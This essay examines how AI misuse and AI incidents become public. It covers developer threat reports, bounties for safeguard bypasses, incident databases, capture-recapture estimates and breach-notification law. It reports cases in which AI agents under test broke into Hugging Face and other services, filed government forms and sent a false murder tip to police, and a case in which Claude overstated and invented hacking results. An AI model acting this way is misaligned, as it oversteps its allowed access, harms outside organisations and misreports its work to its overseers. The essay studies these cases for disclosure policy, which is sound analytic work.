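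The February 2026 edition, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, also returns to a case the company had reported on in 2025. It shows a golf-themed message from a "pig butchering" network, a group of fraudsters who befriend people before drawing them into fake investments. Follow-ups like this are valuable because, unlike reports of new cases, they show what an actor did after the first exposure.

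Google and Microsoft can see more attacker activity because they also run email services, cloud platforms and large threat-intelligence teams. In November 2025, Google's team reported on malware that queries an AI model while it is running. The team could study both samples of the malware and the use of Google's own model, Gemini. Microsoft found part of the Russian operation in the table. According to Anthropic, the group had compromised at least three companies that run guest wifi in hotels, and used them to infect the devices of people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft published a report on that method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic described how the group had used AI to run its campaign. A defender needs both accounts to see that the hotel network and the AI workflow were parts of one operation.

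All these companies have commercial reasons to publish. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the research firm Forrester, calls the reports partly marketing, because each one shows customers that the developer detected an attack, stopped it and improved its safeguards. Anthropic was preparing to go public when its September report came out. Such commercial interests give developers a reason to favor cases in which they caught the attacker and leave out those in which a victim or a journalist did. They do not make the published cases false, and Forrester argues that only the model providers could have supplied this evidence.

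### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, is the best-known misuse report, and it shows both what developers can add to shared knowledge of threats and why defenders want more. It describes a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

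Only the developer could have measured that share. Anthropic also reported that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work. These failures may leave little trace in a victim's records, but they matter for judging how well automated attacks work.

Over about ten days, Anthropic investigated the operation, banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The public report came about two months after detection and did not name the victims.

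Security researchers complained that the report also contained no indicators of compromise, such as addresses or file fingerprints. Without them, an organisation that had not heard from Anthropic could not search its own logs for signs of the campaign, and outside analysts could not compare it with others they were tracking. Some doubted the claims about automation for the same reason. Their complaint was fair, because readers had to accept an important finding mostly on the developer's word.

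Indicators would have helped less with this attack than with many others. The group relied mainly on freely available security-testing tools that honest testers also use, so a list of file fingerprints would have produced many false alarms. Its server addresses would probably have been more useful. Anthropic may have shared these with the affected organisations and its partners, but that would not have helped other companies.

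Forrester defends developers more broadly, saying that some critics expect OpenAI and Anthropic to write to the standard of the leading security vendors, although neither company is one. It adds that security vendors themselves rarely discuss attacks on their own systems and often ask customers to sign non-disclosure agreements before sharing details. The comparison explains why the criticism can seem harsh, but readers still need specific details to search for on their networks. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists addresses and domains, which resolves much of the complaint.

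That later report also gives some reason to take the 2025 case seriously. Anthropic found criminals, activists and other states' spies working the same way, with AI agents doing most of the steps. Some of them ran attack software that anyone can download. The report comes from the same company, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it covers more cases and includes details that others can check.

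### Bounties for safeguard flaws

Developers also pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Some offer bounties for a safeguard bypass, a way of getting a model to help with something its developer has blocked. The terms can be stricter than those of an ordinary software bounty. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first bypass of ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards that worked on all of the bounty's test questions. People could take part only by application or invitation, and a non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

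Developers have good reason to keep a bypass secret while it still works, because criminals read bounty reports too. One extortionist in Anthropic's report appeared to collect bug-bounty submissions to learn about specific targets, and claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Those bounties were for ordinary software flaws, but publishing a working bypass for a biology safeguard would be at least as dangerous.

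Researchers who want more openness mostly ask for controlled sharing. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI flaws often affect several companies' models and that researchers should have a way to send one report to all of them. A confidentiality agreement that covers every finding makes this difficult. The person who found the flaw may be unable to warn a second developer, and other researchers cannot learn which kinds of safeguard fail most often. The first developer could pass on the warning itself, but it would then decide who hears about the flaw and when.

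The effect of a confidentiality rule depends on how long it lasts. A rule that expires once the developer has fixed the flaw, and that allows confidential warnings to other developers, would protect the public while still letting others learn from the incident. A permanent rule would keep the flaw secret even after disclosing it was no longer dangerous.

### Irregular and its clients

A series of accidents in 2026 provides better evidence on the timing of voluntary disclosure, because the developers and the affected organisations have published enough dates to show how long each stage took. These were control incidents, which happened during tests without anyone's instructions. Unlike in a misuse case, the developer caused the harm itself, so it had more to fear from publicity, but it also had the full record and no criminal to investigate. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how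 a developer would treat a case of fraud.

Several of the incidents involved Irregular, a security company that AI developers hire to test their models' hacking abilities. Its tests should have run in isolation, but some were connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real systems. In August 2026 a spokesperson for Irregular described the three companies' cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The spokesperson declined to say whether other clients had the problem, because an investigation was still going on (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

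A testing company is well placed to warn others because it can see the same fault at several clients, while each client can see only its own case. If Anthropic had found the open connection first, Irregular could have checked its tests for OpenAI and Meta the same day. Whether anything like this happened is unknown.

The published dates do not show whether a warning from one client could have helped another. Anthropic announced its three incidents on 30 July, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported, and Meta confirmed Irregular's part in Meta's own incident the following week. But the companies may not have discovered the fault in the order they spoke publicly. Even an immediate warning would have helped only if one client found the fault while another was still testing.

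In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar again asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular noticed unusual activity in the tests before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Anthropic had not addressed this question in its reply to an earlier letter of 10 August. If nobody was checking the logs, there was no early discovery to share.

Irregular's spokesperson gave the investigation as the reason for saying nothing more. Testing contracts commonly have confidentiality clauses, and Irregular's clients compete with one another, but there is no public evidence that a contract stopped Irregular from warning a client. A company can have good legal reasons not to answer a journalist and still speak freely to its customers. Irregular has not disclosed enough to establish whether a contract stopped it from warning clients or it warned them privately.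 Martin reports that it planned to publish advice on running such tests safely.

### When people found out

The dates are clearer for three other groups of incidents. The table separates an early attempt against Hugging Face from the break-in that followed. All dates are in 2026.

| Event | When it happened | Who detected it, and when | When those affected were told | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
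| OpenAI's agents probe Hugging Face | From 13 May | OpenAI found part of it by 26 August; an outside researcher found more in September | OpenAI privately told Hugging Face about the researcher's findings by 17 September | Partly on 26 August, by OpenAI; more fully on 17 September, by Reuters |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI had an alert on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face, without knowing who was responsible; 21 July, by OpenAI |
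| Anthropic's model files State Department forms | May and August | Anthropic, by 9 October | Anthropic told the government by 9 October | 9 October, by Anthropic, at first without naming the department |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, in late September | Anthropic told the police on 7 October | 9 October, by Anthropic and the police |

In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it. Hoefer places the discovery in late September, so nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip for about ten weeks, and the company called the police no more than about two weeks after discovering it. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened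 only the time between the discovery and the call.

The police could not have found the problem on their own. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Officers searched the records only after Anthropic called. The tip did not appear to harm the murder investigation, though the department pointed out that such cases involve grieving families.

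The State Department forms are harder to date. None of the 20 visa applications was processed, and the department said its systems were never compromised. Forms were filed in both May and August, so Anthropic had not stopped the behaviour after the first filings, whatever it knew by then. The company itself later reported the episode to the government.

Anthropic did not name the affected organisations in its October account because some of them had asked it not to, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The Philadelphia police chose to speak. It is sensible that the developer owes the public an account of what its model did, while the affected party can decide whether to be named. A government agency has a weaker claim to anonymity than the freight company would, because voters have an interest in how it protects its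 systems.

### How two companies matched their records

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example of what happens when a developer and a victim compare evidence. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it had contacted law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

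On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. According to OpenAI's August technical report, staff at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that their agents had stored elsewhere, and asked the company to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, and an outside account that OpenAI was examining.

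Each company had half of the explanation, and neither had to publish anything sensitive for them to work out the rest within a day of exchanging details. This was unusually easy because both were technology companies with logs and staff who could read them, and Hugging Face had already announced that it was a victim. If Hugging Face had handled the matter quietly, OpenAI would still have found the credentials and could have made contact, but it would have had less reason to suspect that it had caused a serious breach.

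Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI took roughly ten days after the break-in to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were behind the attack. OpenAI was unaware of this for almost all of that time. Its staff told Hugging Face the same day they made the connection and told the public the next day.

The company had missed earlier chances, however. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents behaving unexpectedly and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and reported a flaw in it to the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July, but resumed its hacking tests the next day. Its incident response leaders did not yet understand how important the earlier behaviour was.

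The information was inside one company, so contracts and lawyers do not explain these failures. Better disclosure rules might still have helped by giving staff a reason to write up the May events and send them to someone who could compare them with June's. The prompt report to JFrog suggests that OpenAI shared information quickly when it had a familiar procedure to follow. Security researchers have reported flaws to software makers this way for decades, but there was no equally settled custom for reporting an AI agent that had misbehaved without doing obvious damage.

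### What OpenAI disclosed later

OpenAI's first announcement left out many details. Three days later, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. That was a fair reason in the first week, when a confident answer could easily have been wrong.

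At the end of July, OpenAI said its agents had entered four accounts at four other services, but it did not name the services. Reuters identified one as Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, and a Modal executive confirmed that the agents had compromised one of the company's customers. The executive said Modal's own platform was secure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI names Modal but calls another service only "Organization 1".

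The report runs to 37 pages and gives dates for the missed alerts, including some that embarrass the company. OpenAI wrote it after an investigation involving outside lawyers and experts assisting them, including the security company CrowdStrike. A similar arrangement leaves many breached companies with nothing in writing. OpenAI's report shows that a company can involve lawyers in an investigation and still publish a detailed account. OpenAI could release the facts while withholding the legal advice, and it controlled which facts to include.

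The disclosure was only partly voluntary. Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company in early August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the report appeared. OpenAI had promised a technical report in July, so the pressure may not have changed its plans. Most developers that stop an ordinary fraudster will not receive such a letter.

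OpenAI also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, and they produced 91 pages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the warning signs of May and June or the company's response after 13 July. An outside review is more convincing when the reviewers can follow the evidence to earlier dates.

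In September an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and tested the site for weaknesses as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that its August report had covered the event. According to the Reuters story in Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), other researchers thought the activity went further than the report described. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the May activity was part of the July attack.

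Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching the May activity at the time could have prevented the break-in. That is plausible, since OpenAI might have tightened its tests two months earlier, but the changes it made after the alert of 5 July were not enough. The stronger point is that outsiders may discover incidents before the developer does. Two people familiar with another incident, at the software library RubyGems, told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' involvement only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had discovered it.

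Outsiders could do this because the agents had left traces on public websites. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, asked AI developers to release more data whenever their agents affect other organisations' systems. A developer would find it harder to release data on the freight company's intruder, whose prompts contain stolen files and the names of four other businesses. An outside researcher has no public trace of that attack to start from and would not know which developer to ask.

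## What the public record of AI misuse is missing

An outsider is likely to see only one document from the freight company's case, the letter to its drivers. The letter leaves out the ransom, the old password and the AI model, so a researcher who collected such letters would record the case as an ordinary data breach.

### How often people misuse AI

Police forces deciding how many AI specialists to train and insurers setting next year's premiums both need to know what share of incidents involve AI. Most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, as the MIT researcher Neil Thompson notes in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides addressed to NIST. His note accompanies a chart of fast-growing incident numbers and doesn't include an estimate of how many are missing.

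Thompson's group asked more than 270 experts to rate AI risks. The experts put cyberattacks and weapons development among the top three, and gave each of the three a 30 to 50% chance of causing severe or worse harm within five years. Expert judgement is a sensible stopgap while the public record is incomplete, but the experts presumably based their views partly on that same record.

Those cases can give the wrong share even if every one of them is true. Suppose that AI plays a part in a share *a* of all incidents. AI incidents become public with probability *p*, and other incidents with probability *q*. Among public incidents, the share that involves AI is then:

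*ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*)

In an example with invented figures, AI plays a part in 200 of 1,000 incidents, so *a* = 0.20. One in 20 of these becomes public (*p* = 0.05), compared with one in ten of the others (*q* = 0.10). Outsiders see 10 AI incidents and 80 others, and conclude that AI plays a part in 11% of incidents when the true share is 20%.

If *p* and *q* were equal, the public share would be correct on average, even if few cases became public. The error comes from the difference between them, and it is unclear which is larger for real incidents. The freight company's investigators dropped the question of AI, which lowers *p*, but journalists and AI developers have reasons to favour cases that involve AI, which raises it.

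A change in *p* can also look like a change in crime. If editors become more interested in AI stories and *p* rises to 0.10 in the invented example, AI's apparent share increases from 11% to 20%, even though attackers use AI no more than before.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody counts

Ecologists estimate how many fish a lake holds by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If 15% of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about 15% of the fish in the lake. Statisticians call this capture-recapture, and it also works on lists of incidents.

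Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insurer lists 120 AI misuse incidents in a year and an AI developer lists 80, with 12 on both lists. The insurer has recorded 15% of the developer's incidents. If it also recorded 15% of all incidents, there were 120 × 80 / 12 = 800 incidents in total. The two lists together contain 188 different incidents, so about 612 are on neither.

This works only if someone can recognise the same incident on both lists. The freight company's insurer filed the case under the policyholder's name, but the developer has only folder names from the intruder's conversations. If an analyst could match only 4 of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate would rise to 2,400. Sealed files and reports that call a victim "a logistics company" cause missed matches like these, unless the two sides can match records without revealing names.

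The method also assumes that being on one list does not affect an incident's chance of being on the other, which is doubtful here. A large attack is more likely both to lead to an insurance claim and to trip a developer's filters, so the lists would overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate would be too low. If many of the developer's cases were in countries where the insurer sells no policies, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. A third list, such as one from the police, would help an analyst test for such links.

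### What listed companies kept from investors

There is some measured evidence of companies withholding information about ordinary cyberattacks. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied attacks on listed US companies between 2010 and 2015, and summarised the results in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They separated attacks that companies announced from attacks that companies knew about but kept quiet until an outsider, such as a customer or the hackers themselves, revealed them. An attack counted as withheld only if it stayed undisclosed for at least two days after the company learned of it.

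Of the 276 incidents in the study, companies disclosed 143 and withheld 47. They treated the other 86 as too minor to matter to investors.

| Average for each group | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then found by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in share price over three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Fall in share price over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |
| Severity score, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Company's own damage estimate, as a share of its market value | 0.62% | 1.81% |
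| Financial analysts following the company | 14 | 10 |

The researchers conclude that companies hide their worse attacks. The share prices are better evidence for this than the other measures. The severity scores are close, and only 32 of these cases came with a damage estimate, too few to rule out chance. Investors may also have been punishing companies for the concealment itself, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for that.

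The study also estimated that announcing an attack and staying silent would lower a company's share price equally if investors saw about a 40% chance that it was hiding an attack. Investors mark down a silent company's shares slightly to allow for that chance, so silence makes sense only when an announcement would lower the price more. The researchers assumed that disclosed losses spread evenly from zero to the largest loss managers will admit. The average was 0.72%, so the largest is about 1.44%. At that point, the loss from an announcement equals the markdown for silence, which is the probability of a hidden attack multiplied by the average hidden loss of 3.56%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives about 40%.

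Managers therefore disclose an attack once investors already see roughly a 40% chance of one. The share of attacks that companies hide is a different figure, and it remains unknown because the study could include only hidden attacks that later came to light. The researchers point out that listed companies disclosed only about 300 attacks in the period, while Verizon put breaches across the US private sector at more than 20,000. But many of those breaches hit companies with no shareholders to inform, so the ratio greatly exaggerates concealment from investors.

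A follow-up by Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in the withheld cases, which suggests that managers knew the attacks mattered. Managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it where state law clearly required them to report it.

The data are more than a decade old and contain no AI agents, but companies' motives for silence have probably not changed much. If AI misuse follows the same pattern, the cases that companies announce are milder than those they keep quiet. A freight company with 400 employees probably has fewer outsiders watching it than the companies in the study.

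### Where incident databases find their cases

Researchers who want to count AI misuse usually start with public databases. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and encourages them with a leaderboard of contributors. The OECD's monitor scans reputable news media for reports of harm.

Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, with figures apparently from 2025, puts the AI Incident Database at 1,140 publicly disclosed incidents. The OECD's mostly automated tracker was adding about 330 incident reports a month, enough to pass that total in four months. The difference probably reflects how each tracker collects and counts cases more than how much harm AI does.

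Both depend heavily on someone first making the event public. A reporter is more likely to hear about a deepfake of a famous chief executive than about a freight company that paid $180,000 and signed a confidentiality clause. Reporters also rely on victims and the police, who may not know that the attacker used a model. Public submissions can fill some of these gaps, but the people who know most about the freight company's case have professional reasons not to submit it.

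Even with a complete set of press reports, incidents would be hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. The freight company's intruder used the same model against five businesses, so one database might record one incident and another five. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry, so trends by cause are unreliable.

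Developers' records would fill some of these gaps, but they are incomplete too. Waqas (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds 4th Claude AI Hacking Incident Missed in Earlier Review* that Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models during tests, then found a fourth that its first review had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million test transcripts. Misuse by criminals who disguise their requests should be harder to find than break-ins during a company's own tests.

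Sidhu and colleagues also cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service failures, so the figure does not apply to crime, but it is a reason to want victims' reports alongside developers' logs.

### Causes, failed attempts and safeguards

Freight companies need to know the root causes of other break-ins, as well as an accurate count, to decide where to spend a limited security budget. If most AI-assisted intrusions begin with the password to a forgotten account, a haulier should close old accounts before it buys software to detect AI-written code. Closing accounts will help much less if most intrusions begin with unknown flaws in booking software. The letter to the drivers contains no information about how the break-in began.

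Records of failed attacks help a company choose between defences, because successful attacks alone don't show what share of attacks each defence stops. Suppose 100 intruders attack companies that use login system A and two get in, while ten attack companies that use login system B and one gets in. If the public hears only about the break-ins, A looks worse, although it stopped 98% of attacks and B stopped 90%.

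Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses to detect danger, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The target of a failed attempt has little reason to call a lawyer or an insurer, so often nobody records the attempt. Confidentiality therefore explains only part of why near misses are missing from the public record.

AI developers have a similar problem judging their own safeguards. A developer deciding whether to spend more on filters, identity checks or faster bans needs to know which of them stopped attackers. It can see from its logs that a banned user went away, but not whether the user gave up, opened an account with a rival or switched to a downloadable model.

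The ban came after the ransom payment, too late to protect the freight company. The developer does not know what happened to the other four businesses afterwards, so it cannot tell whether the ban protected them. A regulator that wanted to require every developer to use the best safeguards would have to rely largely on developers' own accounts of what worked.

### AI in insurance claims and investigators' figures

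Governments that want to reduce AI-assisted crime can restrict models or pay for better basic security. The right balance depends partly on how much AI adds to attacks. Insurers have thousands of old and new cases they could compare to estimate this, but they rarely sort them by whether attackers used AI.

In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews cites Panos Leledakis, who runs the IFA Academy, as saying that most insurers do not publicly label such losses as AI incidents, and that many treat them as extensions of cyber, fraud or professional liability cover. An employee's payment after a deepfake video call might therefore be recorded as fraud, and the freight company's ransom as cyber. Anyone totalling the cost of AI misuse would have to go back through both sets of files.

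Published figures on insurance claims involving AI can also include cases that don't involve criminals. The insurer Coalition analysed nearly 200 claims from 2023 to 2025 and found that chatbots featured in 5% of those about web privacy, or ten claims at most. The claimants all alleged that chatbots on companies' websites had recorded their conversations without consent.

The insurers and investigators who met at the 2025 roundtable of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law saw AI mainly in automated phishing, compromised advertising technology and tracking tools that misused data. They agreed that the industry's loss models do not yet account for AI. Those models treat incidents as largely independent, but an attacker with AI can use one method on many companies at once. Some participants feared large simultaneous losses, while others said AI had so far shown up as a build-up of small,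 frequent claims. An insurer needs to know which group is right to decide how much money to hold in reserve, but cannot find out from files that do not mention AI.

Security companies publish more specific numbers. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) reports findings by the security firm Gambit, whose researchers also found that the agents had installed software on retail sites to copy customers' payment details. This is good evidence that criminals can use freely available agents on a large scale.

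The public record cannot show what share of all intrusions involve AI. To make that possible, an incident-response firm would have to publish how many cases it investigated, how many of those it checked for AI use, what it accepted as proof of AI use, and how often it found none.

### The 14-minute attack

A warning helps the next victim most if it comes within hours or days, when a company can still change a password or take a system offline. The four other businesses in the freight company's case needed a warning that week. Even a quick public warning can contain very little, as a television interview in November 2026 shows.

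David Kennedy, a former NSA hacker, told CNN about a breach at a customer he was still helping. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) reported the interview on 20 November and noted that nobody had independently verified his account. Kennedy said AI agents probed the company's systems, used valid login details and exploited a flaw in how its application handled two-factor authentication. They copied a substantial amount of data and encrypted the entire file system, all within 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems began to fail.

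Kennedy did not name the customer, as a client in the middle of a breach would expect. Kennedy also founded two security companies, TrustedSec and Binary Defense, according to SAINTCON's conference page *Dave Kennedy*, and has a commercial interest in public concern about such attacks. The account may still be true, but for both reasons outsiders need other evidence to confirm it, and the customer, its lawyers and Kennedy's team hold nearly all of that evidence.

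Even the number of agents is uncertain. The article's subheading refers to more than 30 AI agents, but its text refers to more than 30 types of agent, which could mean hundreds of copies. It is also unclear how the investigators recognised them as AI agents, or which model they ran on. An AI developer would need to know the model to search its own logs for the attacker.

The case has nevertheless entered the public record. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* is an entry in an online incident register that finds cases through news feeds. It lists eight facts, each sourced to the IBTimes UK article, which is based on Kennedy's interview. The register marks the evidence as "press reporting only" but still gives the incident a severity of four out of five. A researcher who downloaded only the scores would miss the caveat.

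The register's advice to companies to test their two-factor systems for logical flaws and watch for fast, automated probing is sensible. But a defender would also want to know whether the flaw was in the customer's own code, which would put few others at risk, or in a supplier's product, which may expose every other buyer. If it was in a supplier's product, Kennedy or the customer may have told the supplier privately, which would have been the safest first step, but the public would not know.

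Microsoft's account of another fast attack gives defenders more information they can use. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked a tool called CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruder reached subscriber records and within 13 minutes planted web shells (small programs for controlling a server remotely) on three machines. Other providers can look for the tool and for web shells without knowing which company was attacked.

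### Known methods and noisy reports

Some of the missing detail would change very little. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that fast, automated attacks are nothing new, citing the Morris worm of 1988 and the self-spreading malware of 2017. Hutchins says the defences that stop even the fastest attacks are familiar and do not require AI. The freight company's case fits this argument well, because cancelling a former employee's password would have shut out the intruder whether a person or a model wrote the scripts.

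For a company deciding what to do immediately, Hutchins is probably right most of the time. The argument is weaker for Kennedy's case. A worm typically repeats a method that its author built in, whereas Kennedy described agents that found a flaw in one company's application and exploited it within minutes. If that is accurate, defenders have less time to find such flaws themselves. The investigators' records could show whether Kennedy's description is accurate. Familiar defences also do not help an AI developer learn which safeguards failed, or an insurer estimate how many claims to expect.

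Security companies and AI developers already publish summaries of many of the most novel cases, so defenders may learn most of the new techniques from these summaries without seeing confidential files. But novel cases are a poor guide to what attackers usually do.

More reports could also make the record worse. Sidhu and colleagues warn that wider mandatory reporting would burden both the organisations that file reports and the authorities that receive them, especially if staff have to read each one. They add that collecting incident reports does not by itself reduce risk. A security team learns almost nothing from the hundredth report of a forgotten password, and vague reports may cause it to overlook a serious case.

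That account still helps anyone measuring how common forgotten passwords are, though full reports on every case are an expensive way to do it. An insurer could choose 100 claims at random and pay investigators to check each one for signs that the attacker used AI. If they found signs in 20, the share among all the insurer's claims would probably be between about 12% and 28%. These numbers are invented too, and the check would miss attackers who left no such signs. But a small random sample would avoid the largest bias in the public record, because nobody would have chosen the cases for being newsworthy or safe to disclose.

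## Breach-notification law

Every US state now has a law requiring companies to notify people whose personal data has been breached, and the European Union has a similar rule. These laws reveal thousands of incidents each year that would otherwise stay private, but lawmakers wrote them mainly to protect people from identity theft, not to teach other companies how attacks work.

### When a company has to notify

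California passed the first state breach-notification law, and the other states followed its outline. According to Murciano-Goroff's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* (2019), the California law covers a person's name combined with another item, such as a social security number, driver's licence number, password or medical information. The duty to notify begins when an unauthorised person has acquired this information, or the company reasonably believes one has. Encrypted data count only if the intruder also took the key, according to Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022).

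California makes no exception for harmless breaches, but many states do. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) has a table showing such an exception in about 30 of the 51 laws (counting the District of Columbia's). In those states, a company does not have to disclose a breach that it concludes will not hurt anyone. States also differ in what triggers the notice requirement. Most require notice when someone acquires the data, some when an intruder merely had access to it, and a few only when there is misuse or a risk of it.

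Since 1 January 2026, companies have had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify affected Californians. They may take longer if the police need the delay or if the scope of the breach is still unclear, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30-day notice requirement* (2025). A company that holds data for another business has to tell that business, which then notifies the individuals. Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements* lists five other states with a 30-day deadline. Thirty states have a looser standard like California's old one, which required notice "without unreasonable delay".

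If a breach affects more than 500 Californians, the company must also file a notice with the state's attorney general within 15 days of notifying those residents (LexBlog, *California amends breach notification statute*, 2025). Only 34 states require any report to a state agency, according to SC Media.

Penalties vary widely by state. In 2009 the maximum civil penalty was $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas and $500,000 in Florida, while many states set no maximum (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*). Some states also let affected people sue. The law that applies depends on where the affected people live, so a trucking company with drivers in nine states may have to follow nine laws.

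### From one state to fifty

California's governor signed the law in September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003. The original act, which the law firm Steptoe reproduces, states that victims of identity theft must act quickly to limit the damage. Joe Simitian, one of the legislators who introduced it, also wanted to give companies a reason to improve their security. He later said the bill became law partly because of "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures".

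No other state followed until 2005, but 45 had a law by the end of 2009. Alabama and South Dakota were the last, in 2018. Congress has passed notification rules for particular industries, such as healthcare and finance, but no general law.

### Telling regulators and investors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also tell the affected people if the risk to them is high.

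The European Commission has proposed relaxing this rule in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies would have 96 hours to notify the authority, and would report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, using a common template (LexBlog, 2025). The EU's data-protection authorities support the longer deadline and the higher threshold (*Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, 2026). Governments were still negotiating the text in May 2026, when the presidency of the Council circulated a revised version (Council of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The change was not yet law on 20 August (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, 2026).

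The extra day would probably matter little. White & Case (2026) quotes a lawyer who points out that first reports are necessarily very general and that companies send the details later. The higher threshold would matter more, because authorities would stop hearing about moderate-risk breaches. These breaches are minor for the people affected, but the intruder may have used the same method as in a serious one.

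To protect investors, US securities law requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists what the disclosure must cover. The rule has applied since December 2023, so it did not cover the listed companies that hid attacks between 2010 and 2015. A company still decides for itself whether an incident is material, and the four days do not start until it has. Opponents have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to rescind the rule, in a petition that appears in the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025).

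| | California | GDPR | US securities rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outsider acquires listed personal data | A breach of any personal data, unless a risk is unlikely | An incident that the company judges material |
| Deadline | 30 days from discovery | 72 hours from awareness, for the regulator | Four business days from the judgement |
| Recipients | Residents, and the attorney general above 500 people | The regulator, and individuals if the risk is high | Investors and the public |
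| Main contents | What happened and which data were involved | The breach, its likely effects and the company's response | Nature, scope, timing and likely financial impact |

None of the three requires a public account of how the intruder got in.

### Whether the laws reduce identity theft

Because states adopted their laws at different times, researchers can compare those that had one with those that did not. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, gives a simple example. Colorado, which had adopted a law, went from 92.5 identity theft reports per 100,000 people in 2006 to 89 in 2007. New Mexico, which had none, went from 83 to 87.5. The estimated effect is Colorado's change minus New Mexico's:

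(89 − 92.5) − (87.5 − 83) = −8 reports per 100,000 people

This assumes that reports in Colorado would have risen as they did in New Mexico if Colorado had not passed its law.

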